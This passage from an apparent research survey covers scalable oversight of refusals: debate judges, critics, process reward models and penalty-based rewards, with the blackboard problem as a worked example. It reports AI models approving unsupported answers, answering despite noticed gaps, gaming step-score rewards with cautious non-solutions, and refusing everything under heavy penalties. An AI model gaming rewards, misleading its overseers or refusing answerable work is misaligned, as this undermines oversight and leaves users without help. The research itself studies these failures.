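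The gpt-oss judge failed to make a similar check. The critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result for *n* = 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special case for zero, and approved it with 99% confidence. Among the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts, the share that showed real checking fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate. In the three pairings that gained from debate, that share was at least 88% in both settings.

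The two conditions are only a plausible explanation, because there were just five pairings. Both conditions were met in the same three pairings and neither was met in the other two, so the data cannot show whether one alone would be enough. The pairings that gained were also the most capable, which could also explain the gains. A language model rated how much the judges checked, and no person verified its ratings.

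The successful judges finished with macro-F1 scores within three points of their critics'. They seem to have adopted their critics' verdicts, which helps only as long as the critic is competent and honest. The experiment did not train critics to win, so it provides little evidence about a critic that has learned which objections persuade the judge.

### What a critic can show when evidence is missing

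A critic can show that code is wrong by giving the judge an input on which it fails, but no single passage can prove that support for an answer is missing. This matters because the judge in the programming tasks was told to reject a program only if there was "a concrete failing input with a traced wrong output", and to accept any defensible interpretation of details the problem left unspecified. Under similar rules, a judge would have to approve "Jon Moeller", because nothing in the passages supports or contradicts the name.

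Every task in the study was also supposed to have a correct answer, so the results bear on *A*, the payoff model's approval rate for answers to answerable questions. For the first Qwen judge, *A* fell from about 0.86 to 0.79 as it approved fewer wrong programs. This drop makes refusing slightly more attractive, but the results don't show whether a critic lowers *b*, the approval rate for answers to questions that have no supported answer.

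Elasky and colleagues encountered tasks whose wording left the answer open. In their earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges endorsed 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they read only the program. The researchers attribute this to the benchmark, where many task descriptions allowed two readings but the tests accepted only one. For example, one description called for a sales chart with shading for the standard deviation, but did not specify whether each product needed its own band. The researchers revised 768 of the 1,140 tasks and excluded four. A critic who objected that the original description was ambiguous would have been right, but the judge could only call the program correct or incorrect. The researchers recommend allowing a judge to conclude that neither participant's position has support.

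Such objections are easier to judge if the critic has to provide a "witness", a piece of evidence that the judge can check without reading the whole solution. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to mathematics. A critic who calls a question ill-posed can offer two incompatible readings of it, and one who calls a solution obscure can point to an important step that has no justification. The second kind of objection is close to saying that an answer lacks support, and the judge has to examine only that step.

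In their test, eight models raised 618 objections to one another's answers. Panels of models upheld 566 and rejected only 10, and people settled most of the rest. A stronger model checked the critiques and agreed with 88% to 96% of them, depending on the critic, so the panels probably weren't just deferring to the critics. But people ruled on only one claim that a question was ill-posed, so the test gives little evidence of how well judges handle such objections. The scoring also gives no credit for a justified refusal. A model that declines to answer loses, and neither side scores on a question that turns out to be ill-posed.

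*ClaimReceipt* (2026), which concerns records of what AI agents did, defines evidence as sufficient for a claim if and only if, whenever two possible runs leave the same evidence, the claim is true in both or false in both. This suggests another kind of witness. A critic could show a gap by describing two runs that leave the same evidence, with the claim true in one and false in the other. In the P&G case, the critic would point out that the diaper passages could read the same whether Moeller or Jejurikar was in charge. That makes the objection concrete, but the judge still has to confirm that no passage rules out either man. The definition is also too strict for ordinary documents, because a passage that names the CEO could be wrong.

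A critic's report should at least distinguish missing evidence from contrary evidence. The system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), which checks whether agents met stated criteria, marks verdicts that rest only on a lack of evidence.

### Gaps that critics miss

A critic can help a weaker judge only if it notices that an answer lacks support. Much of the available evidence concerns models that solve or check problems without advising a judge. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on mathematics problems with added contradictions or errors. The models reported the flaw in 4.0% to 40.5% of cases when not told to look for one, and in 53.5% to 77.9% when told to. The instruction made the most difference for o4-mini, whose rate rose from 4.0% to 74.2%.

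As a rough calculation from these rates, suppose a judge always follows the critic, approving an answer if the critic finds no gap and a refusal if it finds one. If the critic misses a share *m* of the gaps, then *b* = *m* and *r* = 1 − *m*. Without the instruction to look for flaws, every model missed more than half of the gaps, so refusing would never be the better strategy, even if the critic never objected to a supported answer. With the instruction, and assuming that the proposer gets every answerable question right, refusing would be the better strategy above *u* = 0.64 with the best critic and 0.93 with the worst. Newer models may do better, but missing evidence may also be harder to spot than a contradiction.

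Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, found signs that four small and medium-sized models overlook missing steps. The models read worked solutions to school mathematics problems and judged whether each answer followed. They approved 78% to 99% of the solutions from which Madiraju had deleted a required step. The largest model objected to 29% of solutions with an invented fact but only 5% of those with a missing step. Some approvals were defensible, because a reader could infer the missing step from the rest.

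A model is also less likely to notice that information is missing when someone has supplied something usable in its place. In one of Madiraju's problems, the text gave no price for Jones's goods. When asked for the total in dollars "given that Jones was born in Ohio", a model replied that it had no financial information. When told instead that Jones sold each item for $3, it calculated $42. Accepting a price from the person asking is reasonable, but a critic who accepts one from the proposer will overlook the missing evidence. Similarly, in 85% to 100% of the reviewed cases where a critic in Elasky and colleagues' study endorsed a wrong answer, it had adopted the proposer's framing of the problem without checking it.

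False premises in ordinary questions are also easy to miss. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used real Reddit questions, half of which rested on a false assumption. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B directly whether the premises were sound, its average score was 0.93 for questions with sound premises and 0.84 for the others. A critic that separated the two groups so weakly would be of little help to a judge.

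In *RPCBench* (2026), a test of models on recommendation tasks with faulty premises, 26.9% of the responses whose reasoning had identified the fault did not report it in the final answer. If a critic did the same, a judge who saw only its final message would take the omission as agreement.

A stronger critic can also find a gap and underestimate it. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5-Pro both to write and to critique proofs for open mathematical problems. The critic accepted one proof that relied on a technical assertion its references did not prove, and human referees later rejected the proof. When the researchers gave it to the same model again, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It recognized how serious the gap was only after seeing a human solution.

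### Objections to sound answers

Critics also object to answers that deserve approval. In the experiment with five pairings, they rejected 1% to 3% of correct puzzle solutions and 4% to 16% of correct programs. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of how a program runs is easier to make convincing than a false rule for a puzzle, because the judge can check the rule against several examples. A false claim that something is missing may be easier still, because the critic only has to assert it. The grading rules in *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (2026) would not catch such a claim, since they don't require evidence for comments about missing content.

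An objection to a correct answer can be valid. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that a critic rejected the reasoning behind 181 of 195 correct answers. People checked eight of those rejections and agreed with all eight, but that is too few to rule out a substantial error rate. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), researchers reviewed 25 apparent false alarms by judges of document-based answers. None was a clear false alarm, and in 22 cases the judge had found a real error other than the one the researchers had planted.

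A critic graded only on the final answer has no reason to make such objections. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about their study, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say they left out mathematics partly for this reason. In pilot debates, models often reached the right number through illogical steps. A critic who objects to the missing support loses if the grading rewards agreement whenever the number is right.

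Agreement among critics does not settle whether a flaw exists. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 agents all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw, even though some had been assigned to attack that claim. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. When the claim is that evidence is missing, the nearest equivalent to such a test is to let someone who disagrees look for the evidence.

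Peer review is an example because authors can answer a reviewer's complaint by pointing to the relevant part of their paper. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) collected 800 claims from reviews of machine learning papers, including claims that experiments or figures were missing. When labelers used only the paper, they could not determine whether 359 of the claims were supported. When they used the discussion between authors and reviewers instead, that number fell to 84, and they classed 189 claims as unsupported. Some of this difference may come from labelers taking the authors' word, since authors have an interest in denying flaws.

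Models did poorly at judging the same kind of claim without those replies. Working from passages retrieved from the paper, five models matched human labels on 23% to 34% of 300 claims, while always answering "partially supported" would have matched 36%. The comparison may be unfair if the human labels relied on the authors' replies, but then the replies contained information the models needed. Rebuttals added nothing in the programming tasks, where a failing input can be enough to show the error. They may matter more when a critic says that no passage names anyone, because the proposer can then quote one that does.

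## Does checking each reasoning step catch a missing premise?

A critic who reads a whole answer can overlook the one sentence in which the solver fills a gap in the question. Under process supervision, a judge assesses each step separately, including that one. In principle, this should catch the missing premise. If each step follows from the question and the earlier steps, the answer follows from the question too. So when a question doesn't determine an answer, any solution that reaches one must contain a step that doesn't follow. But whether the judge objects to that step depends on what it has learned to look for.

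### How a step checker learns

A process reward model is a reward model that scores steps instead of whole responses. It reads a problem and all or part of a solution, and estimates for each step the probability *q* that the step is correct. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, distinguish two designs. Discriminative models are classifiers. If the label *y* is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, training reduces the loss

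−[*y* log *q* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *q*)],

which is large when the model is confident and wrong. Generative models write out their checking in words and end with "correct" or "incorrect" for each step.

The labels first came from people. PRM800K, a 2023 dataset, holds about 800,000 of their judgments on the steps of model-written solutions to mathematics problems. In the experiment that produced it, training on step labels worked better than training on final answers, and the resulting system solved 78% of a representative sample of competition problems. The labelers could also report a problem as broken, but they could not attach that report to a particular step.

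Human labels are expensive, so later projects had models produce them. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) explains that Math-Shepherd labels a step by the estimated chance of reaching the correct final answer from it. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) presents a similar method in URSA, a training pipeline for problems with images. In URSA, a model completes the solution 16 times from a given step, and the step counts as potentially correct if at least one of these attempts, called rollouts, reaches the right answer. A rollout label therefore records whether a step can still lead to the answer in the key, not whether the step follows from the earlier ones, so an unfounded guess gets a good label if it happens to be right.

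Most uses of a process reward model need one score for the whole solution, such as picking the best of several attempts. *FreePRM* (2025) uses the last step's score. The URSA pipeline averages the step scores. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining the geometric mean of the step scores with the lowest score, so that a single fatal step counts heavily. Its main experiment is still to come.

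### The blackboard problem

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) includes a competition problem with one condition removed. Someone writes a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The edited version omits the original condition that the integers start at 1.

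A model with ordinary reinforcement training answered 37. Its solution comes down to five steps:

1. Let the integers be *a*, *a* + 1, …, *a* + 17, which makes 18 numbers.
2. Their sum is 18*a* + 153.
3. If the erased number is *a* + *m*, the other 17 add up to 17*a* + 153 − *m*, which must equal 602.
4. So *m* = 17*a* − 449. Since *m* lies between 0 and 17, *a* is 27 and *m* is 10.
5. The erased number is 37.

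Steps 2 to 5 are correct. Step 1 fixes the length of the list, which the problem does not do, although the step looks like just a choice of notation. The fraction shows only that the number of remaining integers is a multiple of 17. Four lists of positive integers meet the conditions.

| Numbers on the blackboard | List | Sum of the rest | Erased number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27 to 44 | 602 | 37 |
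| 35 | 18 to 52 | 1,204 | 21 |
| 52 | 10 to 61 | 1,806 | 40 |
| 69 | 1 to 69 | 2,408 | 7 |

The next possible length is 86, but the average of 86 consecutive positive integers would be too high whichever one was erased. The deleted condition selects the last row, so the original answer was 7. A solution that assumes there are 35 numbers gets 21 with equally sound arithmetic. A judge who checks only the calculations would accept all four answers, because the only fault in each solution is the unstated assumption about length.

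How a step checker judges step 1 depends on its labels. Shukla and colleagues define a valid step as one that follows from the problem and the preceding steps, and step 1 doesn't meet that definition. Rollout labels depend on the answer key. If the person who deleted the condition left 7 in the key, step 1 gets a bad label because it can't lead to 7. A step that assumes 69 numbers gets a good label, although the problem supports that assumption no better. If the key is "I don't know", a step that assumes a length gets a bad label unless some later attempt withdraws the assumption.

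The method for combining step scores matters even when the checker finds the fault. Suppose the checker gives step 1 a score of 0.1 and every other step 0.95.

| Rule | Score for the whole solution |
|---|---|
| Last step | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.78 |
| Geometric mean | 0.61 |
| Lowest step | 0.10 |

An overseer who approved every solution scoring above 0.75 would accept the answer 37 under the first two rules. Averaging works less well on longer solutions, because one unsupported sentence among 50 sound ones barely changes the mean.

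The lowest-step rule can also penalize a justified refusal, because a refusal has steps too. Shi and colleagues show a second model, trained partly on unanswerable problems, that correctly replied "I don't know" but gave as its reason that infinitely many combinations of length and first number give the same average. Only four do. A checker that marks false statements would be right to mark this one, and the refusal could then score as low as the invented answer.

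A better refusal would name two of the lists, such as 27 to 44 without 37 and 18 to 52 without 21. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that both lists fit the problem. Because their missing numbers differ, this proves that the problem has no single answer. Someone who refuses to answer in the P&G case has no such short proof.

Repeated attempts could also expose the gap if they assume different lengths. The framework of Shukla and colleagues includes a measure of agreement among answers, which would be zero if attempts split evenly among 37, 21, 40 and 7. But they suggest that valid steps with inconsistent answers point to unstable sampling or a mistake in reading off the answer. In the blackboard problem, the inconsistency comes from the premise missing from the question. If every attempt assumes 18 numbers, the answers agree perfectly and the measure gives no warning.

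### Omitting a condition and inventing one

*SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing test of whether process reward models notice that a solution leaves something out. The researchers used GPT-4o to insert one of 20 kinds of error into correct solutions to mathematics problems, and kept 2,995 flawed solutions after filtering. Some of the errors are omissions, such as a deduction that drops a key condition or a step that gathers the relevant facts but misses a core definition.

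On steps with a missing definition or principle, six process reward models scored between 45 and 62, while five general models prompted to act as critics scored between 65 and 74. Omissions don't seem unusually hard for the process reward models, since four of them scored within four points of their overall results on deductions that drop a condition. But those overall results were modest, and the highest was 68.

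In one example from the benchmark, a solution to a differential equation never uses the given point to work out the constant *C*. The process reward model missed this omission in step 2 and flagged only step 5, where the deduction went wrong. That was still enough for an overseer to reject the solution. The blackboard solution has no errors after the first step, so a model that missed the problem there would have nothing later to flag.

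All of these problems are answerable, so the scores are limited evidence about missing premises. When a solution drops a condition stated in the problem, the checker can find the fault by comparing the two. In the blackboard problem, the solution adds a condition that the problem lacks. The checker has to detect that the number 18 has no source, and a phrase such as "let the integers be" does little to prompt that check.

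Madiraju's experiment with deleted steps suggested that general models also tend to let gaps pass. Training a generative checker could reinforce this tendency. Khalifa and colleagues had a reasoning model write step-by-step checks of solutions from PRM800K, and kept only the checks whose verdicts matched the human labels. Training on a thousand of these checks, which covered 8,000 step labels, produced a better checker than training a discriminative one on 712,000 labels. But if a labeler had accepted a step that rests on an unstated assumption, this procedure would discard any check that rejected the step. It is not known how often this happened.

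### Models often notice the gap and answer anyway

A judge who reads the steps has another source of information, because the solver may point out a missing premise. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* with four sets of unanswerable questions. The simplest set asked for the value of formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(*a* + *b*). The largest contained 582 school mathematics problems, each with one necessary number removed by the researchers. People then checked that each problem could no longer be solved.

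The researchers split each model's reasoning into steps and had GPT-4o judge three times whether each step expressed doubt that the question could be solved. The table shows the results for three reasoning models on the school problems.

| Model | Responses that express doubt | Average step of first doubt | Average number of steps | Final answer declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 2.0 | 54 | 16.5% |
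| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 83.3% | 3.9 | 55 | 24.6% |
| s1.1-32B | 100% | 1.6 | 80 | 16.0% |

The first doubt in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning typically appeared in the second step, and the reasoning then continued for about 50 more steps. Its responses averaged 3,246 tokens when problems were missing a premise, compared with 1,226 when the same problems were complete. Most of the extra text revisited the question or contained guesses about what the user meant and trial assumptions. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, expressed doubt about every undefined formula but never declined to answer.

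Some models without reasoning training did better with far less text. GPT-4o declined 46.9% of the school problems in about 200 tokens. But OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, declined 55.7%, more than any other model in the comparison. Fan and colleagues suspect that reasoning models write so much because their training rewards don't limit length. They also found that the habit spreads easily. After they fine-tuned a small ordinary model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the formulas, it wrote longer responses and declined less often.

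These rates of doubt come only from questions with a missing premise, so a model that doubts everything would also score 100%. AbstentionBench provides a partial check. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as refusals, they caught more of the unanswerable questions but also flagged more answerable ones, especially with s1.1, whose developers trained it to write "Wait" and criticize itself. Many of s1.1's doubts are probably a habit of style. An overseer therefore can't treat every expression of doubt as a reason to approve a refusal.

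AbstentionBench also shows the effect of reasoning training more directly, by comparing models with the versions they were built from. Across 20 datasets, the two reasoning models declined 24% less often on average when they should have. The drop extended to mathematics and science, where their accuracy on answerable questions had improved. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate, but it declined no more often, and on one dataset it declined less often. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average rate of justified refusals.

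That comparison of reasoning models covers only two pairs, but newer work has similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. The prompt warned the models that information might be missing and told them to stop and decline if it was. The reasoning versions were still worse at declining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were better at declining. In the reasoning versions, a mention of the missing information usually came within the first quarter of the text.

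Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often models fail to notice missing information and how often they notice it but answer anyway. Qwen3-30B-Thinking recognized the missing information in 52.9% of unanswerable questions but declined to answer only 21.1%. For a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 45.3% and 18.6%. Both models therefore answered more than half of the questions they had recognized as incomplete.

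The recognition rates are much lower than the 83% to 100% that Fan and colleagues found. The two teams used different questions, with medical cases in the newer study, and they probably applied different standards. A passing doubt about whether a problem makes sense is easier to find in a long text than a clear statement that a particular condition is missing. If the stricter standard is the better guide, a judge who relied on the solver's remarks would miss about half the gaps.

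Gu and colleagues then moved the check to the start with Judge-Then-Solve, a method that trains a model to examine the question and write "answerable" or "unanswerable" before solving it. If the model writes "unanswerable", it must stop and decline. This almost eliminated cases in which the model recognized a gap and answered anyway. But Qwen's recognition rate was 72.9%, about the same as the 72.8% that a prompt achieved without training, so it still missed more than a quarter of the gaps. The method also made the distilled DeepSeek model worse on questions with enough information. It answered 92.4% of those instead of all of them, and its share of correct answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8%.

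### Training data without doubts

A model might learn to suppress its doubts from the solutions it studies. The URSA pipeline is an unusually explicit example. Its first stage turns 1.43 million existing examples into about one million worked solutions, with Gemini 1.5 Flash writing or rewriting the reasoning in most of them. Finally, a model checks each solution using a prompt that requires it to be free of doubt and lists phrases to avoid, including "more conditions are needed", "the answer seems questionable" and "let us assume".

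The instructions for writing the solutions have the same purpose. One is to trust the given answer and not ask for additional information. Another forbids requests for more information because "the given conditions are sufficient". Gemini sometimes wrote "we must trust the answer" or "let me assume", which the researchers took as a sign that it could not solve the problem naturally.

This is reasonable for a problem that really has the recorded answer. A solution with a complaint about missing conditions is then wrong, and one with assumptions added just to reach the answer is a poor example to learn from. The ban on "let us assume" could also remove some unsupported premises, but it would not catch the blackboard solution, whose assumption begins with "let the integers be".

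The filter does harm when a problem is defective. If a problem had lost a condition by accident, the checks would remove a solution that pointed this out and keep one that reached the recorded answer without mentioning it. Gemini could often write the second kind of solution because it was given the answer before it wrote the reasoning. The number of defective problems in the data is unknown. All the checks together removed about 30% of the examples, so at most that share was removed for expressing doubt.

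The filter applies to the solutions used to train the solver, not to the step labels used to train the process reward model. It can still affect the reward model indirectly, because the reward model starts as a copy of the solver trained on the filtered solutions, and many of its labels come from that solver's own attempts at problems with known answers. A step that questions whether one of these problems is solvable would often lead away from the recorded answer and get a bad label, so a reward model could learn to treat doubt as a sign of error. This is an inference from how the pipeline works, since the researchers did not measure how their reward model scores steps that express doubt.

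The step labels do include one kind of check on premises. For about 302,000 examples, Gemini altered a condition in a correct solution so that it misstated what the image showed, continued from the mistake, and labelled every later step as wrong. This trains the reward model to reject premises that contradict the problem, but the assumption of 18 numbers doesn't contradict anything in the problem.

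Training on step scores can also make a model less accurate. When the URSA researchers added the average step score to the reward for a correct answer, the model did worse than with the answer reward alone. It learned to write short, cautious analyses of the given conditions that scored well but did not solve the problem. The researchers then used the scores only to reduce the reward for correct answers whose step scores dropped sharply, which worked better. Neither version rewards a refusal, because every problem has an answer in the key.

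### Process reward models on unanswerable problems

No published experiment appears to have tested a trained process reward model on unanswerable problems, so it is unknown how often such a model would accept an invented premise or penalize a justified refusal.

Researchers could build the missing test without much difficulty. They would take pairs of problems, one with a needed condition and one without it, and collect both answers and refusals for each problem. The process reward model's scores for these four kinds of response would give the four rates in the payoff model. If it often marked the reasons for justified refusals as faulty, *r* could fall below *b*, and training would then favor guessing.

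Such a test would need careful labels. When two of the researchers behind the blackboard example reviewed 300 edited competition problems from each of two models, their chance-corrected agreement on which were properly unanswerable was only 0.519. About 13% of the edits by the better model, o3-mini, were faulty. People in general may find the task easier on simpler questions. In a small study by Tsvilodub and colleagues, 83 participants recognized unanswerable questions more often than chance, but were less accurate on those than on answerable ones, mainly in mathematics.

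The same team came closest to process supervision of refusals. They trained small reasoning models with a reward that depends partly on the reasoning, although the judge of the reasoning was a prompted language model and not a process reward model. The judge reads each sentence and reports whether it mentions missing information. If a response has *n* sentences and the first such mention is in sentence *k*, the reward is

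0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*) / *n*.

A response is right if it correctly answers an answerable question or declines an unanswerable one. Suppose a model first mentions the missing premise in sentence 10. If it declines in sentence 12, it scores about 0.92. If it declines only after 40 sentences, it scores 0.63, and if it answers after 40 sentences, it scores 0.13.

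The trained models declined more of the unanswerable questions, and their accuracy on answerable ones fell by only about three percentage points. Their reasoning also became 44% shorter on average. But rewarding only correct responses also increased justified refusals, and it lowered accuracy by about two points. The process term therefore seems to have mainly shortened the reasoning. A simple length penalty shortened it further but lowered accuracy by nine points.

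The judge only has to find a sentence that mentions missing information. It doesn't have to decide whether information is missing, because the researchers already knew that from how they had built or chosen the questions. An overseer without that knowledge could reward a model for claiming that a complete problem has a gap.

The formula could also discourage a model from voicing doubts. If a response that never mentions a gap incurs no penalty, a model that answers an unanswerable question without comment earns 0.5, compared with 0.13 for one that raises the problem early and answers anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues considered whether models would learn a related trick, delaying their first mention of the gap, but found that the mentions stayed in about the same place or came earlier. Testing whether some models learned to stop mentioning the gap would require counting how often the reasoning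 behind wrong answers mentions it before and after training.

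## Can training reward refusals when the overseer cannot check them?

If developers know in advance which training questions have answers, a program can reward refusals by comparing each response with a label, without assessing any evidence. Shi and colleagues trained four small open models this way in the experiment that produced the blackboard example.

### Training with known labels

The training data came from about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3-mini made some of them unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition or making it vague. A question about subsets of the numbers 1 to 2,015 became a question about subsets of "some positive integers". Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. A program gave one point for correctly answering an answerable problem or refusing an unanswerable one, and zero otherwise.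 If the labels are right, this program is the perfect judge in the payoff model.

Shi and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement training, in which every problem has an answer, makes models refuse less. They call this the hallucination tax. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterward. The table compares ordinary training with training in which unanswerable problems replaced 10% of the data. The first three results columns show the share of unanswerable questions that each model refused.

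| Model | Word problems | Edited competition problems | Factual questions | Accuracy on a 2023 contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

Qwen2.5-7B lost eight percentage points on the contest, which has only 40 problems. The smallest model lost ten points there but learned to refuse almost none of the mathematics problems, so needless refusals probably don't explain all of these losses. On the other four sets of answerable problems, no model lost more than five points.

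The smallest model began to refuse reliably only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of the data. The payoff model suggests a reason. If 10% of the problems are unanswerable and a model can't tell which, refusing everything earns 0.1 points per problem, so answering everything earns more if the model solves over 11% of the answerable ones. With a 30% share, that threshold rises to 43%, so a weak model can earn more by refusing everything until it learns when to refuse. The smallest model's average accuracy on answerable problems stayed at about 49%, so it did learn to be selective.

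The results on factual questions are harder to interpret. Training on mathematics led Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. But all the answerable test questions were mathematics or physics problems, so a model that had learned to refuse every factual question could have produced the same results.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. Two researchers reviewed a sample of the edits and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's valid, though they agreed only moderately (a kappa, or chance-corrected agreement score, of 0.519). Training may therefore have rewarded needless refusals on about 13% of the problems labelled unanswerable. If those problems make up 10% of the training data, that is only 1.3% of the data, but an overseer who understands the problems less well than these reviewers would probably mislabel more of them.

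In *Abstain-R1*, Zhai, Liang and Kang argue that a model should also explain what is missing, and they design a reward that depends partly on the explanation. Labels can help here too, because a designer who deleted a condition from a question knows what a good explanation should mention.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Another approach gives every refusal the same score, so that nobody has to assess it. A correct answer earns +1, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the model's answer is correct with probability *p*, answering earns on average

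*p* − λ(1 − *p*) = (1 + λ)*p* − λ.

This is greater than zero, the score for refusing, when

*p* > λ / (1 + λ).

The model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% confident when the penalty λ is 1, 75% when it is 3, and 90% when it is 9. Kalai and colleagues suggest these three confidence levels for test instructions, though their preprint pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, which would give a threshold of 67%.

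The overseer still has to judge answers, and if it makes mistakes, *p* is the probability that it accepts the answer, not that the answer is right. The weak judge from the payoff model accepts 80% of answers to answerable questions and 40% of answers to questions with no supported answer. With a penalty of λ = 1, a model trained against this judge should refuse once it is 75% sure that no answer has support. With λ = 3, it should refuse once it is 12.5% sure, and with λ = 9 it should refuse everything. Only penalties between about 0.67 and 4 make the model refuse some questions and answer others, and a designer who doesn't know the judge's error rates can't calculate that range.

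In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) call this kind of training Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. Without a penalty, the model almost never refused and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty λ of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. These models refused 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones.

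Larger penalties were riskier. With λ = 10, the model at one point refused 97% of the easy puzzles, but it ended up refusing about 10%. With λ = 20, it learned to refuse everything, which earns zero. This was not the best policy under that reward, since the λ = 10 model averaged 0.56 points per puzzle when Mohamadi and colleagues scored it with the larger penalty.

When a larger model was trained on difficult problems from the MATH dataset, raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised refusals from almost none to 34.39%. Correct answers fell from about 89% to 63%, a loss of about three correct answers for each error avoided. Raising λ only to 1 cut wrong answers to 6.25% and lowered correct answers by only about one percentage point.

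Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the penalty for a wrong answer at −1 and varied the score for a refusal. If a correct answer earns 1 and a refusal earns *s*, answering is better when the probability of being correct is above (1 + *s*)/2, so *s* = 0.3 gives a threshold of 65%. On multiple-choice medical questions, this reward cut a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's error rate from 32.5% to 10.3%. Correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%, and the model refused 41% of the questions.

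A smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, answered 46.8% of questions correctly before training, but refused every question after training with the same reward. Answering everything would earn about −0.06 per question, while refusing everything would earn 0.3. If the model couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, refusing everything may have been the best policy it could find, unlike in the puzzle experiment with λ = 20.

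On open-ended mathematics problems, the same training did not teach Granite to refuse. Before training, it had said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its responses, so there was almost nothing to reward. Jha and colleagues then added a preliminary stage, in which they replaced a random 30% of the answers in the training data with "I don't know". The final model refused 39% of the problems but got only 57% of its remaining answers right, compared with 66% for the model that had skipped this stage and answered everything. It had apparently not learned to refuse the problems it would get wrong. The comparison is rough, because the test had only about 100 problems and the two models had trained with different scores for refusing.

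All of these puzzles, problems and exam questions had answers, so the models were learning to report their own uncertainty. None of their refusals was justified in the sense used here. The same reward would favor refusing when the evidence supports no answer only if the grader usually marked unsupported answers as wrong.

### One model for several penalties

A suitable penalty depends on how serious an error would be, so a developer might want one model that adjusts to a penalty stated in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one to do this, but its refusal rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 points across separately trained models.

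*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why an earlier method of this kind failed. That method used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight responses are refusals and six are wrong answers. The division then cancels the size of the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, so each refusal gets a training signal of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58 whether λ is 1 or 9.

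He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow an accuracy target in the prompt. When the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's refusal rate rose from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

### Rewards that make evasion pay

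Error penalties can work only if the reward depends on the answer. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal terms and words. The prompt asked the model to finish with "Yes" or "No", but the reward did not depend on whether it did. On 320 test questions, the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

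The trained model may have left questions unanswered because its responses were cut off, rather than because it learned to avoid commitment. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the reward kept rising with length beyond that point. Responses grew until they filled the limit, which could cut off an answer on the last line. Sahoo and Shenk say that only a test with a higher limit could separate the two explanations. The trained model was right on 65.7% of the roughly 35 questions it answered (95% confidence interval 49% to 79%), compared with 55.6% of those it answered before training, so there is no clear sign that it became worse at the law. These results come from a single training run.

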